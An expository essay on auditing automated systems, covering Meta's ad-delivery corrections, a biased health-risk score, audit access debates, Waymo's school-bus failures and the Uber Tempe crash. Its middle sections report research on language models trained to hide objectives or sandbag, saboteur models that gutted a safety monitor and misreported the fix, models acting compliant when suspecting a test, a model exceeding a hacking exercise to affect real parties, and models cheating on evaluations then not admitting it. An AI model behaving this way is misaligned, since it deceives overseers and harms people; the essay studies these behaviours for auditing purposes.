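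It is also some evidence against Buijsman's prediction that repairs without a diagnosis will often fail in new situations. Meta built the VRS for housing ads, but it worked on ads for golf and hair products, probably because it keeps measuring the gap and responding to it, and so doesn't need to anticipate why a particular ad will be skewed. This suits a system that shows the same ad a thousand times and can correct itself along the way. Imana and colleagues noticed that the VRS took a few hours to have an effect. A hospital deciding on one patient's treatment can't correct the imbalance later in the same way.

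With the same budget, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average when the VRS was on, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. The campaigns were small and short, and the two versions of an ad may have faced different competition because they went to different lists. But most of the pairs differed in the same direction.

### Meeting the target without widening access

The settlement counts a housing ad's impressions rather than the people who see it. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Half of its impressions go to each sex, so with an evenly split eligible audience its variance is zero, even though 100 men and only one woman have heard about the apartment. The researchers recommend counting people instead.

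Meta could also meet the targets by *leveling down*, which means closing the gap by showing an ad to fewer people in the favored group without showing it to more people in the other. This appears to have happened with the hair product ad, which Meta's software delivered mainly to Black users and women when the VRS was off. In four of six comparisons, turning on the VRS reduced the ad's reach in both groups. Six comparisons of one ad cannot show how often this happens to real housing ads.

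The targets also give an ad with 1,000 impressions the same weight as an ad with a million. Because 19% of the larger ads may exceed the 10% limit for race, Meta could apply the VRS mainly to small advertisers and leave out the biggest campaigns. To estimate the possible effect, Imana and colleagues examined nearly 33,000 political ads from 2024, assuming that spending on housing ads follows a similar pattern. The largest 19% of the ads accounted for 79% of impressions.

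There is no evidence that Meta exploited this. In Guidehouse's figures, coverage was a little higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for all ads with at least 300, although this is weak evidence about the very largest campaigns. Guidehouse could settle the question by comparing the sizes of the ads that met the limits with those that did not, as Imana and colleagues suggest.

These gaps illustrate Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have to meet it as a target. Low variance would be a reasonable sign of fair access if nobody were trying to achieve it. But software built to lower the variance may do so in ways that do little for access, even if nobody at the company intends to cheat. The same risk will arise in Meta's August 2026 settlement with 29 states over harms to children, which sets maximum error rates for age checks, according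 to Biometric Update's *Meta agrees to enhanced age assurance in $18B settlement*.

The targets also don't help an individual who missed an ad. Someone who never saw an apartment listing has no decision to contest and normally won't know the listing existed. To address this, the settlement separately requires Meta to keep all active housing ads in a public, searchable library. People who think to look there can find listings regardless of what the delivery software predicts about them.

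### A simpler correction

Some of the cost of the VRS may come from Meta's design. Imana and colleagues compared the VRS with a simple alternative, dividing the budget equally among the groups and running a separate campaign for each. They ran separate $5 campaigns for Black men, White men, Black women and White women, then compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used the VRS.

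In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people at a lower cost per person, and this held for Black users, White users, men and women. Equal spending does not guarantee equal numbers of impressions, and the researchers do not present the method as a finished solution. But the result undercuts one step in the outcome argument, the assumption that a system people can understand must perform worse. People can understand only the correction here, because splitting the budget doesn't explain why Meta's software skews delivery either.

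The method would raise legal difficulties. The settlement bars housing advertisers from targeting people by protected traits, so Meta would have to split the budgets itself, using its own estimates of users' race. The Justice Department had accused Meta of disparate treatment partly for intentionally classifying users by such traits. A court might accept the practice if its purpose was to equalize access, but the VRS avoids the question because the bidding software never receives a user's race. The law can thus treat two systems with similar results differently because of what each relies on, which an outcome target can't do.

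### When the target no longer applies

Meta chose to extend the VRS to employment and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. Imana and colleagues tested the hair product ad under these labels too. Without the VRS, 60–65% of its impressions went to Black users. With the housing label, the share fell to 43–44%, close to the share of Black users in the matched audience. With the employment or credit label, it was still 55–60%, and the variance stayed above 10%.

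This evidence comes from only one ad, run on three audiences, and Meta may have had other reasons for configuring the system differently. Still, Meta had the technology to reduce the skew and appears to have used it much more forcefully where a court could enforce a numerical target. That supports the claim that consequences change what organizations do. It also suggests that the improvement in housing ads might not last after the obligation ends.

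The agreement was due to expire on June 27, 2026. Neither the Justice Department nor Meta appears to have announced an extension or said whether the VRS is still running. The department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, as updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the last covering the period to August 2024. The department released Meta from its original claims when the VRS went into operation, so it would probably need a new case based on later conduct to demand anything more.

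The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta's ads. But the VRS offsets the software's predictions each time an ad runs, and experiments with it switched off showed that the underlying skew remained. If Meta turned off the VRS for housing ads, the old pattern of delivery would probably return within hours, and outsiders would have to buy test ads to detect the change.

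## From a bad outcome to its cause: a health-risk score and models with planted faults

Meta's bidding software offset the skew in housing ads without anyone learning what had caused it. In a well-known American health care case, researchers also began with an unequal outcome, but they traced it to a choice the software's developers had made, so they knew what to change.

### A score that predicted the wrong thing

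US health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs who would benefit from extra help. The software gives each patient a risk score, and those with the highest scores get help first. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one such program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The program covered about 70 million patients a year, according to SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, *Dissecting algorithmic bias*.

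The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score. If the score measured how much help people needed, the two groups should have been about equally ill, but the Black patients were considerably sicker and showed more signs of uncontrolled illness. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who received extra help, and the researchers estimated that this share would have been 46.5% without the disparity.

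This happened because the program's developers wanted to find people who were going to get sick but trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients because access to care is unequal, so the program underestimated Black patients' risk.

Suppose, for example, that the program correctly predicts that two patients will each cost $6,000 next year. If the health system spends $1,500 on each of the first patient's chronic conditions but only $1,200 on each of the second's, the first patient has four conditions and the second has five. The program gives them the same score even though the second patient is sicker.

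Checking these predictions against actual costs would have revealed no error, and the slides report that the real program also predicted costs accurately. But the program was wrong about need, which nobody could discover without measuring illness separately. This complicates the argument for judging a system by how often it is right. An impact ratio wouldn't have settled the matter either, because a sicker group should receive help at a higher rate.

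Obermeyer and colleagues needed patients' scores and health records, and they had to know what the developers had trained the program to predict. They did not need an explanation from the program, and even an accurate one might not have helped. An explanation that attributed a patient's low score to low past spending on her care could have been true, and it would have sounded sensible to anyone who assumed that sick people cost more.

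Knowing the cause also changes which repair looks best. A health system could copy Meta's approach and raise Black patients' scores until patients with equal scores were equally ill. That would close the racial gap but do nothing for other people who get less care than they need, such as those far from a hospital. Training the program to predict illness instead could help them too. This fits Buijsman's view that repairs based on a diagnosis carry over better to new situations. But the new target would also have flaws, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses.

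### What auditors need to see

Many auditors never learn what a system's developers trained it to predict. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call access to this kind of information *outside-the-box access*. It covers training data, code, documentation and the results of a developer's own tests. They also want auditors to have *white-box access*, which would let them inspect a model's internal workings and train it further. When they wrote, outside audits of the leading AI systems relied mainly on submitting inputs and reading outputs.

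Casper and colleagues argue that a tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so queries can prove that a fault exists but cannot, without further assumptions, prove that it doesn't. They give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Black-box tests could produce many conversations without pandering. The auditor would have much stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander if its internal activations could be shown to contain no trace of whether the user was liberal or conservative.

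The example is less helpful when the activations do contain the information, which is the more likely case. A capable model's activations will often encode a user's stated politics, and the auditor would still have to find out whether this affects the model's answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect.

They make a stronger case about what happens after an auditor finds a fault. With black-box access, the main remedy is to train the model on the inputs it got wrong, which may leave the underlying problem in place. Other researchers nearly erased language models' safety training by training them further on a few harmful examples, which suggests that the original training had not removed the dangerous abilities. An auditor who can trace a fault to a particular component can propose a narrower repair, as Karvonen and Marks did for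 race and gender in hiring models.

Information about development can also help assign blame, because it can reveal things that no amount of querying the finished model would. Training records may show that a risk came from a deliberate choice, and internal test reports show what the developer did after learning of a problem.

Developers worry that deeper access would leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors analyze the model remotely without copying it, or work at the developer's premises under confidentiality agreements. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.

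### Matching the access to the claim

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat black-box access, the ability to query a model, as the minimum for every auditor, and would add more only when an auditor needs it to test a particular claim. They start with queries because these test the model that people will actually use. Developers can produce very different models from the same training data, so an auditor who has seen only the data cannot tell how the finished model behaves. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the model's parameters to inspecting every component too.

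They also describe a fault that an auditor might have caught on paper. Around 2017, one of the objectives Facebook used to rank posts gave an emotional reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. As with the health-risk score, the developers had chosen a measurable target that differed from what they wanted.

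To decide how much access an audit needs, Cen and Alur treat it as a hypothesis test. If *f* is the system, *g*(*f*) measures how far it breaks a rule, and the system complies when *g*(*f*) is zero or less. For a rule that two groups' approval rates may differ by at most 5 percentage points, the measure is:

*g*(*f*) = |rate for group 1 − rate for group 2| − 0.05

If the true rates are 50% and 42%, *g*(*f*) is 0.03 and the system breaks the rule. But an auditor usually sees only a sample of decisions and has to start from a presumption. If the auditor presumes that the system complies, the company has little reason to hand over more information, because weak evidence won't overturn that presumption. If the auditor presumes a violation, the company has to supply enough evidence to overturn it. Cen and Alur criticize New York City's hiring law for requiring statistically significant audits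 without specifying which presumption applies. A test that presumes compliance can reject that presumption, but it can never confirm it with statistical significance.

The evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim. In the health-risk case, researchers could use scores and medical records to show that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. To show that the choice of target caused this disparity, they also had to know the training objective. Proving that the developers had known about the disparity and ignored it would require internal documents.

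Cen and Alur agree with much of what Casper and colleagues say. They accept that black-box audits cannot reveal a developer's intentions, and that a statistical test may not show how to correct a fault or whether the system made a mistake in one person's case. The two groups disagree mainly about how much access auditors should normally have. Cen and Alur doubt that regulators could run audits at scale if each one had to be tailored to a particular system, and they give more weight to protecting companies' secrets and to the cost of audits.

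### Models with planted faults

Researchers can test how useful different kinds of access to a model are by planting a fault in it and asking other people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their experiment used reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. Reward models have systematic biases, so they sometimes give high scores to answers that people would not prefer.

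The researchers trained a language model to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that four teams of people then investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective. A team that found it could explain various odd habits in the model's answers by a single cause.

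Other auditors have been less successful. In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on a game that compared ten methods of detecting *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance on a test. Black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

Games like these need human auditors, who cannot play again once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI investigator, which can repeat the search any number of times. The researchers planted 14 behaviors in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one behavior per version. One version quietly favored Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally.

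The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. Some models learned from thousands of conversations in which an assistant showed the behavior, and others from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which it had appeared. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder method or a harsher one that explicitly penalized confessions. With 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession, they made 56 models.

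The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools. The table shows some of the results across all models.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
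| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forced opening words for the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

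The three best tools were all black-box. One of them exposed the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. When the investigator made this model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then asked the same questions while posing as people from different companies and noticed the favoritism. None of the tools that used the model's internals helped detect this behavior.

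Internal tools did help with some models. A program that breaks activations down into recognizable topics showed that one model was representing AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI laws. With this tool, the investigator identified the model's bias against regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 through conversation alone. But two of the black-box tools succeeded in 15 of 16.

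The two works address different questions, so these results do not contradict Casper and colleagues as directly as they seem to. Sheshadri and colleagues scored the investigator on whether it could name a behavior. Casper and colleagues based much of their case on tracing a fault to its source and repairing it, which the benchmark did not measure. None of the tools gave the investigator the models' training data or documentation, and researchers in the health-risk case used this kind of information to find the cause of the disparity.

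The investigator also made poor use of its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the raw-text technique without a helper, the investigator never tried the technique. When it examined a model that cheated on impossible programming problems, an internal tool pointed toward competitive programming, but the investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the help an investigator gets in using a technique matters as much as the technique itself, though they think this help may matter less as AI agents become more capable. The human teams in the earlier game may have been better at guessing what a clue meant.

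Even "black-box" methods differ in the access they require. The techniques at the top of the table work without access to the model's internals, but they require control over the format in which the model receives text. Someone with only an ordinary chat window is limited to the methods that succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The advantage of black-box tools also depended on how the models were trained, and was greatest for models that had learned from documents. For those that had learned from conversations and then received the harsher training against confession, no tool of either kind beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2%. A planted behavior may also be easier to find than one that arises by itself, because narrow training leaves recognizable traces. It is therefore hard to say which of the 56 models, if any, resembles a commercial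 model with an unintended fault.

### Sabotage that disappeared in the averages

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a method Anthropic uses on its own models before release. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. An automated program tested all five models, producing about 2,100 conversations. A human auditor who did not know which models were which had two hours to examine the results.

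The auditor classified all five correctly. In one incriminating conversation, a safety monitor kept crashing because it ran out of memory. The model emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious patterns instead of fixing the memory problem, then reported that the service was fixed. The edits to the code showed that this report was misleading.

On its own, the automated program flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually marked the incriminating conversations correctly, but its overall summaries left them out, and the other two saboteurs' average scores were similar to those of the harmless models. The harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones, which made the sabotage harder to see in the averages. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the worst-scoring conversations. Impact ratios can hide individual mistakes in the same way.

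Some of the evidence came from the models' own words, such as a saboteur's written reasoning, which mentioned its goal of harming Anthropic in several conversations. An auditor can reasonably treat such a statement as a lead, even though a model's denial is weak evidence, but the statement still needs checking. In the *AuditBench* experiments, models that researchers had altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time looking into those faults.

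Treutlein and colleagues call their saboteurs overt because they did not train the models to hide from auditors. They left it to later work to study models that conceal their aims or that behave well when they notice a test.

### When a model recognizes a test

In one test conversation, a supposed employee claimed emergency authority and ordered one of the saboteurs to release another AI model without permission. The saboteur considered whether the request was a test, in which case refusing would make it look compliant and might earn it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused, citing company policy, and would have passed a test that judged only its behavior.

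All the methods that don't rely on stated reasons assume that a system treats a test like any other input. Counterfactual testing depends on this most directly. If a hiring model behaves differently on inputs that look like tests, the result may not apply to real applicants, and repeating the test may give the same misleading answer.

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than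 the researchers had expected.

A model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so a high rate of suspicion does not prove that its good behavior is an act. Anthropic tried to measure the connection between suspicion and behavior by examining Mythos 5.2's internals during Anthropic's own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in 43% of the conversations, signs that the model was treating the situation as a test were linked to a concrete choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

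cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how these choices would have differed if the model had not suspected a test. That is a question for a counterfactual test on the suspicion itself. Researchers with white-box access could try to suppress a model's internal representation of being tested, much as Karvonen and Marks neutralized race and gender, and see whether it behaved worse. Someone with black-box access could only make the tests more realistic and hope that the model did not notice.

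Suspicion doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the model connected to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

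Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, looked for the cause by replaying the exercise in simulation. As in the original incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. This looked like a factual mistake that AISI might have prevented with clearer instructions. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

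That result counts against accepting the model's stated reason as the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behavior in other companies' models, and they advise evaluators to treat harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Rerunning the incident under controlled conditions let them test the model's explanation without relying on its honesty.

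Asking models about their conduct has also worked poorly in AISI's other tests. AISI put five leading models through 475 hacking exercises each, and all five sometimes cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When asked afterwards, the models identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Some wrote almost no reasoning at the step where they cheated, so a reviewer would have had little to examine.

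These problems limit what a developer can prove about its own models. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report treats misalignment in high-stakes settings as one of three sources of catastrophic risk, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. The company rated that risk as low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed this claim in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi says the review questions the report's methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

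METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July 2026, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

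In Cen and Alur's terms, METR was judging two claims that need different evidence. Tests of what a model can do may support the claim that it could not cause a catastrophe, though sandbagging can make those tests unreliable too. To rule out misalignment, Anthropic would have to show how its models behave when they do not suspect a test, or understand their internals well enough to predict that behavior. Access also affected METR's judgment, because examples left out of the public version led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

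## Waymo and school buses: logs, recalls and repeated failures

Auditors of language models often have to rely on tests that the models may recognize. But driverless taxis operate on public roads, where other people's cameras record their mistakes, and the taxis store data about what their software was doing. In 2025 and 2026, US regulators used such records to investigate why taxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, kept passing stopped school buses. Every US state requires drivers to wait when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side.

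### What the bus cameras recorded

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator approached a stopped bus from a side street in Atlanta. The car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. A local television station aired video of the incident, and NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. In a statement to Reuters, quoted by The Autopian, Waymo said the lights and stop sign had not been visible from the car's angle of approach.

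The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its own video. All 519 of its buses have had cameras since 2024 to catch drivers who pass illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A district police official said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that no bus drivers had reported a problem with Waymo. But the video showed 19 violations by Waymo vehicles between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

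Atlanta's schools counted six violations between May and November 11, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Nobody was hurt in either city.

The district did not need access to Waymo's software or the company's cooperation to detect this fault. But its video showed only that the cars had moved when they should have waited.

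### A cause and a repair

Waymo's engineers found one cause in October 2025 while investigating a rise in these incidents. The company described it in its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its software to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road.

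Between November 5 and November 17, Waymo updated every affected car so that waiting for a school bus took priority over getting out of its way. On November 24, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked the company on NHTSA's behalf whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall for it. Waymo filed one on December 10, covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The recall put the defect and the claimed remedy on record, so NHTSA could later investigate whether the remedy had worked.

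Waymo's own figures suggest that this fault was only part of the problem. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all dated between September 25 and November 14. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so Waymo had not linked at least seven of them to the fault. The first Austin violation came a day before the faulty release, and Atlanta's count began in May.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman had argued that if the behavior was old, Waymo had either missed it or failed to act, and that if it was new, the miles Waymo cited as proof of safety came from different software. The filing shows that at least part of the behavior was new. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, and a single update then introduced a fault that those miles could not have revealed. This makes it hard to judge a frequently updated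 system by its track record.

### Violations after the fix

The district complained of five violations by Waymo cars after November 5, when the company told it that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars did not receive it until November 17. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) provides stronger evidence, listing incidents on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, which brought the district's total to 24. In early December, the district had lent Waymo seven buses for four hours of tests in a parking lot.

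The district also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while students were traveling to and from school. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning." He had pointed out that about 98% of the drivers ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, since the same software drives its whole fleet and meets many more school buses than any one person does. But Waymo also has an advantage over ticketed drivers, because one software correction can reach every car within days.

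In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the recall fix was adequate. The regulator said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA will also look for the causes of those later incidents.

NHTSA has not found that the fix failed, and its statement that most of the incidents it counted came after the fix doesn't show whether the fix worked. If there were 10 incidents in the three months before a fix and 15 in the ten months after it, 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate fell from 3.3 to 1.5. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA's filing marks the total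 number of incidents as confidential, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for Waymo.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements, without saying what they were, and that it had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging in Austin, where every bus has cameras, although schools close for the summer. It is less informative about Atlanta, where Koopman says reports depend on somebody witnessing a violation.

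The company has also said that its cars do better than people in the same situation. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo said this about the November update. The company repeated the claim in January, after further violations. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record on school buses was much worse than that of human drivers, perhaps by a factor of ten.

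Deciding between them requires knowing how often Waymo's cars meet a stopped school bus and how often human drivers do. NHTSA requested the first figure in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). NPR notes that independent analyses support Waymo's broader claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's cars could crash less often than people do and still pass more school buses illegally.

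### The question sent to Michigan

More is publicly known about the violation of January 12, 2026, than about any of the others. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, described it in a preliminary report published in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB has not determined a probable cause.

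Shortly before 8 a.m., a bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a prompt to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed. The worker replied "No," and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Another vehicle followed it.

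In a count of violations, this incident looks the same as those that led to the recall, but the cause was different. In the recalled fault, the software wrongly calculated that a waiting car was in the way. On January 12, the car waited and then moved after receiving a wrong answer. Completely fixing the first fault would not have prevented the second, so the November fix could have worked as intended while Austin's count kept rising.

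Finding out why the car drove on did not require an explanation from the car. The bus's cameras could show the car stopping and starting, but only records of the remote assistance session could show the exchange with Novi. The car requested information and moved after receiving it, so the prompt was clearly part of the decision process, unlike some chains of thought.

The record doesn't show why the worker said no. The worker might have had a poor view of the lights or been misled by the other vehicles passing the bus. The record also doesn't prove that the car would have stayed where it was if the worker had said yes. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet went too far with its headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026).

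Calling the Austin incident "human error" could also misplace the blame. Waymo set up the system in which a remote worker's one-word answer from another state could send a car past a school bus. In February its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that remote workers only provide guidance and that Waymo "is always in charge of the dynamic driving task," as quoted in SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). That may accurately describe who steers, but guidance can still determine whether a car waits or goes, as it apparently did in Austin.

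Much of this case fits Buijsman's view that reliable corrections depend on knowing the causes of mistakes. Engineers could not have worked out the October repair from a count of violations, and that repair would not have helped with a wrong answer from Novi. But the violations had more than one cause, so knowing one was not enough to stop them. After a repair, a company has to check the records of each new failure to see whether the old fault has returned or a different one has produced the same result.

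It is unclear from this case whether a lasting repair requires a diagnosis. If the lack of citations since March reflects a real improvement, Waymo may have found the remaining causes, or it may simply have trained its software on many more examples of school buses. Data from the December tests would have helped with either.

NHTSA's questions to Waymo suggest how a regulator can use stated reasons without depending on them. The agency asked for a brief explanation of the decision-making behind each violation, along with video from the car and the remote assistance session, and renderings of the paths the software had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users. If those did not make the behavior clear, Waymo was to supply further views of whatever had influenced the decision. The agency could then compare the company's explanation with the data. Failing to answer fully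 could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. In its final report, published in 2019, the NTSB used the car's logs to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unidentified object, and later as a bicycle, switching between labels several times. With each new label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency maneuvers to prevent hard braking for false alarms, and the delay used up most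 of the remaining time.

Uber's logs showed that the failure was inside the software, whereas the record of the Austin incident points to an exchange between the software and a person. Uber's engineers could see from the logs that the software should keep an object's history when its label changes. But the logs could not show why the software had been so poor at recognizing Herzberg. Investigators had to study the software's design to find out, and they found that it did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

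The logs also did not settle who was to blame. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors decided not to charge Uber.

### Replaying a decision

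*Replay* means rerunning a logged decision with one component changed, which applies counterfactual testing to a real event. To replay the Austin incident, engineers would feed the car's recorded sensor data back into the same version of the software and change the worker's answer to yes. If the simulated car stayed where it was, the real car would not have moved without the wrong answer. They could also keep the wrong answer and substitute a different version of the part that predicts other vehicles' movements.

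A replay becomes less reliable as it departs from the recording. If the simulated car waits where the real one kept moving, the recorded vehicle behind it will drive through it, because that vehicle's path is fixed. Engineers then have to simulate the other drivers too, and the result depends partly on how realistic those simulated drivers are.

Changing one component at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the worker had wrongly said no and the software had also wrongly calculated that the car was in the bus's way. Correcting only one of these errors would not have kept the car still. Replaying the event with each correction separately would therefore seem to rule out both components, although together they explain the violation.

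*FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) studied this problem in systems that recommend movies and products. In the experiments, nine programs each nominated items for a user, and later stages merged and ranked the nominations. To find which programs were responsible for an item appearing in the final list or being left out, the researchers switched programs off in every permitted combination and reran all the later stages each time.

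In one example, the system left *Mary Poppins* out of a user's top ten. Switching off either a program called SimpleX-I2I or a group of three other programs changed nothing, but switching off all four lifted the movie to sixth place. SimpleX-I2I had never nominated *Mary Poppins*, but it had supported competing movies.

Li and colleagues count a component as responsible if it becomes decisive after other changes that would not have altered the outcome by themselves. In the theory they use, from the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, a component's degree of responsibility is:

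1 / (1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed. A component that is decisive by itself scores 1, and SimpleX-I2I, which needed three other changes, scores 1/4.

Across 258,809 cases, switching off one component at a time found between 0.36% and 7.45% of the responsible components, depending on the data and how the system merged nominations. The rate is low partly because the nine programs overlap so much, and a system with less duplication should be easier to examine. Trying every combination is practical only when there are few components.

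The researchers also found that different merging methods gave the same outcome in more than 97% of cases, but often differed in which programs were responsible for leaving an item out. Two systems can therefore have almost identical results in an outcome audit for different reasons, and a repair that works on one may not work on the other.

### When the steps are not readable

Investigators could trace what Uber's software did in the Tempe crash because engineers had divided it into stages that passed labels and predictions to one another. Developers can instead train one large neural network to turn camera images directly into steering and braking. Its log can hold the images, the car's movements and the network's activations, but those numbers have no labels such as "school bus, signals active."

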